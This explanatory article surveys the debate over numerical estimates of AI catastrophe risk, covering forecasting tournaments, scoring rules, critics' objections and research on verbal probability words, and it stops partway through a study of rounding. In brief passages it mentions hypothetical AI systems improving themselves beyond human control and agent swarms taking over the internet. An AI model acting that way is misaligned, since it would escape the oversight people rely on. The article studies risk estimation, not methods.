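# Defenses of numerical AI risk estimates from forecasting practice

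## AI catastrophe probabilities and how forecasts are scored

A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published estimates from researchers, company executives and professional forecasters range from far below 1% to nearly 100%. Critics say that nobody has a sound method for producing these numbers and that governments should not act on them. Defenders, most of whom study or practice forecasting, argue that a number is clearer than a word such as "unlikely", that some people have shown measurable skill at predicting unusual events, and that even a rough estimate can improve a decision.

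The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and his earlier employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, responded on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from existing models low but worried about later systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. Financial Express pointed out that the figure was his own and not an official Anthropic estimate.

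Some commentators rejected numerical estimates of AI risk altogether. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described AI researchers as having "no ability or framework" for assigning such probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times's *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), takes the wide spread of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless". But she also thinks the lower published estimates are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgment about how likely the event is.

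Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, recently put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr ran in Greek, conceded that nobody knows the probability, but called the surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, the best attempt it knew of to estimate it.

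### What the published estimates measure

People use "doom" for different events. Scribner found that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Some estimates are also conditional. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, which is not the scenario he expects. Time horizons can also change when estimates are repeated. The Irish Times, for example, changed Hubinger's "next decade" to 2030.

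Surveys usually define the event more carefully. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). LEAP's newest catastrophe question, from May and June 2026, appears in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

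Two other surveys used much broader events. The commentator Richard Hanania reports a December 2024 survey of researchers on "extinction or extreme disempowerment", in which the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

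| Date | Group | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | XPT AI experts | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| June–October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| December 2024 | Researchers, in Hanania | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not given by Hanania | 10% (median) |
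| Late 2025 | 272 experts, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, the highest-rated of 24 risks | 2030 | 21.5% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |

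The rows cover outcomes of very different severity. Losses of $100 billion would be enough to meet the definition behind the 21.5%, the survey result that looks most alarming. That is only about five times the cyber-enabled crime losses the FBI reported for 2025, and far less severe than the death of nearly everyone.

Some comparisons are still possible, because one event can imply another. If AI killed all humans within ten years, it would also have caused a LEAP catastrophe before 2050. Hubinger's probability for a LEAP catastrophe by 2050 must therefore also be above 10%. The median LEAP expert gave that event 5% assuming rapid AI progress and 1% assuming slow progress. So Hubinger disagrees with the typical expert on the panel, and the difference in wording cannot explain the disagreement.

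### How the XPT worked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the tournament as a meeting of two groups with different claims to knowledge about humanity's future. The groups were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological risks. From June to October 2022, they made forecasts, debated them and revised them over four stages, working partly alone and partly in teams, and explained their reasoning in writing.

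The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, while the AI experts' was 12%, about six times as high. For AI extinction, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

Paying people for accuracy about 2100 is not practical, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned rewards for predicting that well. The organizers also gave prizes for good written arguments. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about a distant question, but it directly measures knowledge of other forecasters. The superforecasters did better at it, but their advantage came from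 predicting other superforecasters, whose habits of thought they may already have known.

The groups still disagreed after months of discussion. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the fraction of participants he dealt with. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to treat the 3% as the view of people who build AI systems. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT.

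A survey after the tournament found that the answers depended on whether powerful AI would arrive. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labor) would exist by 2070. Among the AI experts who replied, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

### Two meanings of probability

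On the frequency view, a probability is the share of a long run of similar trials in which something happens. A die shows six about one time in six. Human extinction has no such run of trials, so on this view a "10%" chance of it has no clear meaning.

Subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. It applies to single events, and two people with different information can hold different credences without either having made an error in arithmetic. But each person's credences must be consistent with each other. Nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than a catastrophe that includes it, or give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Anyone can check for consistency without waiting for the event, but the check rules out very little, because a consistent person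 could give extinction a probability of 0.01% or 90%.

Forecasters often base a credence on frequencies. They look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting frequency, and then adjust for what is different this time. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a car insurer, who starts from accidents among drivers in the same city and can then narrow the class by age or type of car. Astral Codex Ten observes that both groups in the XPT reached similar answers wherever the past data were clear. Most participants forecast when the World Health Organization would next declare an emergency by looking at how often it had done so before. The groups disagreed on global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where there was no such count to start from.

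### Calibration, discrimination and the two scores

Once outcomes are known, a forecaster's probabilities can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% probability happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. If it rains on 30% of days in a town and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, she is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

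The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines the two. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher scores are better. Always answering 50% gives a score of −0.693 per question.

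Both scores reward honesty. If a forecaster's real credence is *q* and she states *p*, she should expect a Brier penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². She cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* = *q*, so she does best by stating her real credence. The same holds for the logarithmic score.

The two can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose a bold forecaster, Ana, and a cautious one, Ben, answer the same five questions about the coming year.

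| Question | Happened? | Ana | Ana's squared gap | Ana's log score | Ben | Ben's squared gap | Ben's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts rates | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.051 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.511 |
| Governing party wins election | Yes | 90% | 0.0100 | −0.105 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.511 |
| Warring states sign a ceasefire | No | 5% | 0.0025 | −0.051 | 40% | 0.16 | −0.511 |
| Oil price passes $100 | No | 10% | 0.0100 | −0.105 | 40% | 0.16 | −0.511 |
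| Large bank fails | Yes | 1% | 0.9801 | −4.605 | 30% | 0.49 | −1.204 |
| **Average** | | | **0.201** | **−0.984** | | **0.226** | **−0.649** |

Ana has the better Brier score and Ben has the better logarithmic score. The question about the bank accounts for the whole difference. Ana did better than Ben on the other four questions, but on this one she gave 1% to something that happened. Under the logarithmic score, that answer alone puts her behind someone who says 50% to everything. If she had said 0%, her Brier score would have worsened only from 0.201 to 0.205, but her logarithmic score would have become minus infinity.

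Ana also discriminates better than Ben. She gave an average probability of 62% to the events that happened and 7.5% to those that did not, while Ben's averages were 50% and 40%. Five questions are far too few to assess calibration, which would take dozens of 1% forecasts from Ana, and probably hundreds.

### Why an extinction forecast cannot join a track record

A track record is a list of a forecaster's past predictions and their results. The forecaster states each probability in advance, on a resolvable question, whose answer will be known by a fixed date under fixed rules. The list must include the failures and be long enough for luck to average out. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose method did not work especially well but who heavily advertised his more successful predictions.

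According to Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert predictions is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is about the death of all humans.

Nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction that came true. If people can score such forecasts only when humanity survives, the scores stop rewarding honesty. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with credence *q* in extinction who states *p* receives a penalty of *p*² if humanity survives and none if it does not. Her expected penalty is (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0 for any *q* below 1. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk is 10%, or 60%, would therefore get the best expected score by stating zero. The logarithmic score has the same defect.

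Humanity's survival to 2100 would also do little to show which published estimate was right. Astral Codex Ten asks who would have been right, in a year 2100 without an AI extinction, between people who said 3% and people who said 0.4%. The median probability of survival was 97% among the XPT's AI experts and 99.62% among its superforecasters. An observer who initially found the two medians equally credible would, after seeing humanity survive to 2100, give the superforecasters' figure a credence of 50.7%.

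People can score forecasts of smaller harms. Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to 10% of the world's population. Disasters at the lower end of that range are observable. LEAP includes a similar question, on whether AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters are more worried than the experts on this question, but the two medians are so close that the outcome will give little reason to trust one group over the other.

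## The critics' case against using these numbers in policy

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability is not credible on its own. They said people forget this because most of the probabilities they meet come from a sound method. As an example, they imagined predicting an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without first asking for their evidence.

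The critics hold governments to a stricter standard than private individuals. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, since listeners are free to ignore them. A government that restricts people because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to them, and only the forecaster can provide that explanation. Their example is a limit on the open release of AI models, which would immediately burden people and companies that benefit from open models.

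Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic: counting similar past cases (induction), reasoning from a reliable theory (deduction), or asking for trust in her personal judgment. They argue that all three fail when the forecast is about extinction from AI.

### No past cases and no theory

Induction works well when the process behind the past cases closely resembles the process behind the new one, as with coin tosses. The car insurer's estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, but that is still good enough. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, a possibility in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still treat the event as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

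Narayanan and Kapoor see little in the past that resembles extinction from AI. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that none of these comparisons helps a forecaster judge either. They add that the difference from other forecasts is one "of degree, not kind", because no forecast has a single correct reference class. People can therefore disagree about where past cases stop being useful.

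Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate extinction risk reliably. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, discusses a set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Deadlier attacks are rarer, and the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. The exponent that sets the slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven powers of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and counting them would measure the danger of current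 systems, while the worry is about future ones.

Deduction can sometimes make up for missing cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept asteroid impact as an example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often much larger ones occur. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. This is also an extrapolation, but it concerns a purely physical system. titotal points out that even here, nobody can reliably estimate the chance that humanity would deflect the asteroid.

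With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it must perform about as many computations as a human brain, then estimating that number. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much weaker than the ones behind the asteroid estimate. The calculation also leaves out whether people could control the resulting system.

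A forecaster without a theory can still split a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, but the result can be wrong if it treats dependent steps as independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. If surviving the first stage had guaranteed surviving the rest, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 50%.

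### Why a good record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who relies on judgment must still draw on past cases or some idea of how the world works, but avoids having to explain how. They had hoped to find quantitative models in the XPT participants' written rationales, but found speculation. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. They don't object to such speculation, but they see no reason to trust forecasters' speculation more than anyone else's.

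A forecaster's track record could in principle substitute for an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that track records have proved invaluable in geopolitics. But they argue that records would not help with extinction from AI, because nobody has one on events that resemble it. They return to the example of aliens. If someone very good at predicting elections announced, without any evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record should not change anyone's mind, because elections are too unlike alien landings for her skill to carry over.

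The example is persuasive partly because this forecaster has no evidence at all. The XPT participants gave reasons, though speculative ones, and spent months hearing objections to them. A closer comparison would be an election forecaster who had spent months studying the arguments for and against an alien landing. Her record might then count for something, but the original example does not show how much.

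Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the rarity of extinction. By their calculation, no realistic track record would be long enough to identify a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in a million. They also object that extinction forecasts take too long to resolve, though they accept that reciprocal scoring may get around the delay. It has matched ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it does not make extinction less rare or more like the events on which forecasters have shown skill.

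### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is empirical. They largely agree with Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that unique events can have probabilities. They also allow that forecasts of AI extinction could in theory become reliable, though they do not expect it.

The critics object only to the use of these forecasts in public policy. They are happy for academics to produce them, think they may help companies and other private decision makers, and do not ask forecasters to stop publishing. They want a clear account of the process and evidence behind each forecast, and they praise the XPT for giving one. If they had to rely on any of its estimates, they would choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts'. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and report the aggregate.

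Narayanan and Kapoor do see a place in policy for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because success in predicting earlier milestones is evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well. Their concern with these forecasts is how the milestones are defined. In 2024 more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought exam results could not even show whether AI would replace workers.

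Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting skill carries over from one AI milestone to the next, but deny that it carries over from elections to aliens. A forecast of extinction from AI depends partly on milestones, such as when very capable systems will arrive, and partly on what those systems would do, for which there is no precedent. Someone could accept everything they say about milestones and still think that a good forecasting record helps with part of the extinction question.

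The critics favor policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make extinction more likely. One reader commented that this claim sounded too confident for people who consider the risk so hard to estimate. A person can sometimes know that an action raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but the claim about restrictions is still a judgment about an unprecedented event and also needs evidence.

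In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments work to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to catastrophes. They say they "have not tried to quantify probabilities", but they also call the future they describe "the median outcome", which implies that they think more and less dramatic futures are about equally likely.

### The 2026 repost and its sequel

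When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in 2026, they added a short introduction saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024, though they did not examine any of the newer ones. They said they were not accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that they generally approve of putting numbers on forecasts. They wanted the people who receive the estimates, especially policymakers, to understand that these numbers do not come from "a validated model or method".

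According to the introduction, Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. Murphy and colleagues list him and Tetlock as co-authors on the panel's 2025 report. Most of LEAP's work fits his position, since it concerns AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, but its questions about catastrophe produce forecasts of the kind he tells policymakers not to use.

In the promised sequel, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further than in the 2024 essay, calling warnings of extinction sincere but "simply wrong and counterproductive to AI safety". If nobody can estimate a risk, the published figures could be too low as well as too high, so their unreliability doesn't show that the warnings are wrong. To show that, Narayanan and Kapoor need their separate arguments that AI will transform society over decades and that people can remain in control of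 it. Narayanan sounded milder when he told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about".

In the sequel, Narayanan and Kapoor approve of using expected-utility calculations, which weight the value of each outcome by its probability, to guide policy on biological risks. They cite a 2019 report, from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. They consider the failure to prepare a serious policy mistake. They also think it is worth studying whether swarms of AI agents could take over the entire internet, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. So they will take a large and uncertain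 risk seriously if they think the path to harm is well grounded, but they do not think anyone has shown such a path from AI to extinction.

### A more radical objection

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, hosts of the Increments podcast, reject credences for such events altogether. As critical rationalists, they follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people learn by making guesses and criticizing them. They debated Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, in the program's *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024).

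Masrani researches Bayesian methods in machine learning and has no objection to Bayesian statistics. But he worries, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, that Bayesians who lack data can substitute "beliefs" for it. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he takes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, who started from experts' overall view that AI had about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001%. He says anyone could defend any number this way, and nobody would learn anything. The comparison is a little unfair to Ord, who was reporting the view of a whole community rather than one expert's opinion.

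Chugg and Masrani, in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, also complain that "50%" can mean either that two outcomes are equally likely or that the speaker has no idea. Alexander answers that ordinary words are ambiguous in the same way. He would say "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies, and "no" if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever suggested it. A listener who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask.

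Masrani thinks people should make decisions without credences, by proposing actions, criticizing them as hard as they can and choosing the one that best survives. Alexander had imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within 24 hours. The president would alert the military but not the banana plantations, and Alexander took this to mean that the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president simply sees that alerting the plantations would accomplish nothing. But it is hard to see how the president could know that without some view of what the aliens are likely to do. And if two plans survive, Masrani advises more criticism, which the president may not have time to finish before the saucer lands.

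Narayanan and Kapoor would let a company use a 10% estimate of extinction risk, but Masrani would treat it only as a measure of the speaker's confidence. Critics can reject the numbers and still take the danger seriously. Masrani, for example, thinks the risks of AI call for action because his first idea, to do nothing, did not survive criticism.

Lohn (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He accepts that experts' subjective assessments may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use ways of quantifying uncertainty that do not require a probability.

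### What a defense has to show

A defense of using these numbers in policy has to meet five separate demands.

1. Clarity: a number must tell policymakers more than a word would. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.
2. Demonstrated skill: some forecasters must have done well on questions with known answers, over enough questions to rule out luck.
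3. Transfer: there must be a reason to think that their skill carries over to extinction from AI, on which nobody has a record.
4. Sensitivity to tail errors: there must be some way to catch a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million.
5. Public justification: a government must be able to explain the number to the people who will bear the cost of acting on it. A forecaster with an excellent record could still fail here if she cannot say how she reached her estimate.

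## Numbers compared with words such as "unlikely"

Defenders of numerical estimates point out that people who refuse to give a probability still make claims about how likely things are. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that restricting AI development is "likely" to increase the risk of extinction, and they look for policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". A reader cannot tell whether "likely" means 55% or 95%, or whether "negligible" means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

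Vague words can also make people seem to agree when they do not. In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both could honestly call it "very unlikely", and so could someone who puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, but they praise it for being blunt and avoiding numbers. The statement calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, which someone who puts that risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign.

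### Percentages as a larger vocabulary

Scott Alexander develops the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts who study every planned rocket and conclude that people will not reach Mars by 2050. They have no mathematical model, but nobody would object if their leader called a landing "very unlikely". But trips to Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are also very unlikely, and the Andromeda trip would require new physics. The leader needs more phrases to separate these cases, and her listeners need to know what each one means.

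Alexander notes that "likely" and "unlikely" give a speaker two options, adding "very" and "somewhat" gives four, and whole percentages give about a hundred. Many space agencies would plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars than for a 25% chance. If the leader said only "unlikely", the agencies would have to keep asking her until they learned which chance she meant.

Even a hundred options are too few for his own example, because Pluto and Andromeda would probably both round to 0%. People who disagree about very small risks need fractions of a percent, or odds such as one in a million.

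Alexander also argues that giving a percentage does not imply knowing a lot. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified object whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labeled "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, although we know far more about the fair coin. He concludes that a probability describes how likely each outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate. A percentage can therefore express even a lightly held opinion.

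He treats the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of a global catastrophe from AI in the same way, as a report of what a knowledgeable person believes, like the report that climatologists believe in global warming. He says people who want the reasons should read Bengio's work. The comparison makes the number seem somewhat better supported than it is, because climatologists largely agree with each other, while AI researchers' estimates vary so widely that one expert's figure is weak evidence for that figure over another.

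Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about AI should put the chance that it could destroy the world at 50%. This is hard to apply as a general rule. If the same person considered three outcomes, in which AI kills everyone, some people or nobody, she could not give each of them 50%. Alexander does not rely on the rule, because he thinks everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

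### What "serious possibility" meant in 1951

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent served on the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the estimate. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days after it was issued what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This shocked the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

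Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. He found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the members had worked on the text together without knowing that they disagreed. If each had written down a number, they would have found out before publishing the estimate. Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had "a fair chance" of success, by which they meant about 30%.

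Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the agencies' phrases fixed meanings. They started with eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. They settled on five, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted the scheme. One accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision.

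Kent also noticed that an analyst who follows the chart and calls an event with a 30% chance "improbable" will probably sound much more dismissive than she intends. This matters for catastrophic risks, because a 30% chance of something important deserves a good deal of attention.

In his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer charted the probabilities that 23 NATO officers assigned to phrases such as "unlikely", with Kent's proposed ranges shaded for comparison. The officers interpreted the same phrases very differently. Twenty-three people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but later researchers have run much larger experiments.

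### Experiments on how people interpret the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, publishes numerical definitions of its probability phrases. "Unlikely", for example, means a probability below 33%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how the public understood these phrases in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people gave valid responses (Budescu, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, 2016). They read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

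In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues randomly chose some participants to see the numerical range beside each phrase, while the others could consult the IPCC's table. The second group opened the table only about one time in eight. Average consistency with the official definitions was 27% in that group and 40% in the first. Budescu partly blames the definitions for the remaining confusion, because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than the ones people use in ordinary speech.

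Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 members of the public, just over half of them from Australia. Participants read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had meant. These reports use a clearer list of definitions whose ranges don't overlap, with "very unlikely" meaning 5–20% and "likely" meaning 55–80%. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, an answer of 1–15% for "very unlikely" shares 10 percentage points with the official range. The two ranges together cover 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

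| How participants could see the definitions | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could click the link or use the mouse did so even once. Those who saw the range in brackets did best, unsurprisingly, because they had the answer in front of them. Even so, 18% of their best estimates fell outside the range they had just read.

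In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 participants. Participants' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when they saw numbers, with or without words, and they were also better at telling low probabilities from high ones.

People found "unlikely" the hardest of the four phrases in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. Their best estimates varied more for "unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points) than for "likely" (about 13). This is a particular problem for debates about extinction, where many participants want to call something unlikely but disagree about how unlikely it is.

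*Lost in translation?*, a paper on the IPCC's phrases in different languages, cites earlier research in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a very bad outcome than when it described a more neutral one. So if a forecaster calls both human extinction and a change in interest rates "unlikely", her audience may assume that extinction is the more probable of the two.

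Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel's review *Words or numbers?* (2021) describes how intelligence organizations adopted policies for expressing probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq. Nearly all of them chose standardized language. Their later review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), concludes that assigning ranges to words does not solve the problem. People typically use no more than ten probability phrases and give them broad meanings. For some physicians, "possible" covered a span of 63 percentage points. Readers also tend to interpret phrases for probabilities below 10% as meaning much higher probabilities.

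Dhami and Mandel explain that words also direct people's attention. "A small probability" makes people think about the event happening, while "unlikely" makes them think about it not happening, even if both phrases mean the same number. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. An official who hears that a catastrophe is "unlikely" may take it as advice to do nothing, even if the speaker meant only to describe the odds.

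This helps to explain why, according to Dhami and Mandel, people generally prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but want numbers from others, especially when a decision is important. Words also make it easier for a forecaster to keep her credibility after a mistake. Numbers help a forecaster's reputation less consistently. In experiments by Collins and Mandel, forecasters who gave a low probability to something that then happened looked more credible if they had used numbers, but when the event didn't happen, those who had used words looked more credible.

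### How much accuracy forecasters lose by rounding

More precise language is of little use to people whose judgments are not precise. Kent abandoned eleven categories partly for this reason. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) tested whether forecasters can make finer distinctions than common phrases allow.

They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Two of the study's authors, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, helped lead the project. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts, all in percentages, on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. About half of the forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples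 of 5%.

The researchers first calculated Brier scores for the original forecasts. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the category that a phrase would cover and calculated the scores again. They did this for four sets of categories:

- Two categories, for verbs such as "we judge", which tell the reader little more than that the analyst thinks something is true. A forecast of 3% becomes 25%.
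- Three categories, for low, moderate and high confidence. The same forecast becomes 16.7%.
- Seven equal categories, from guidelines of the US National Intelligence Council. It becomes 7.1%.
- The seven categories on the official US intelligence list of 2015, which are narrow at both ends. It remains about 3%.

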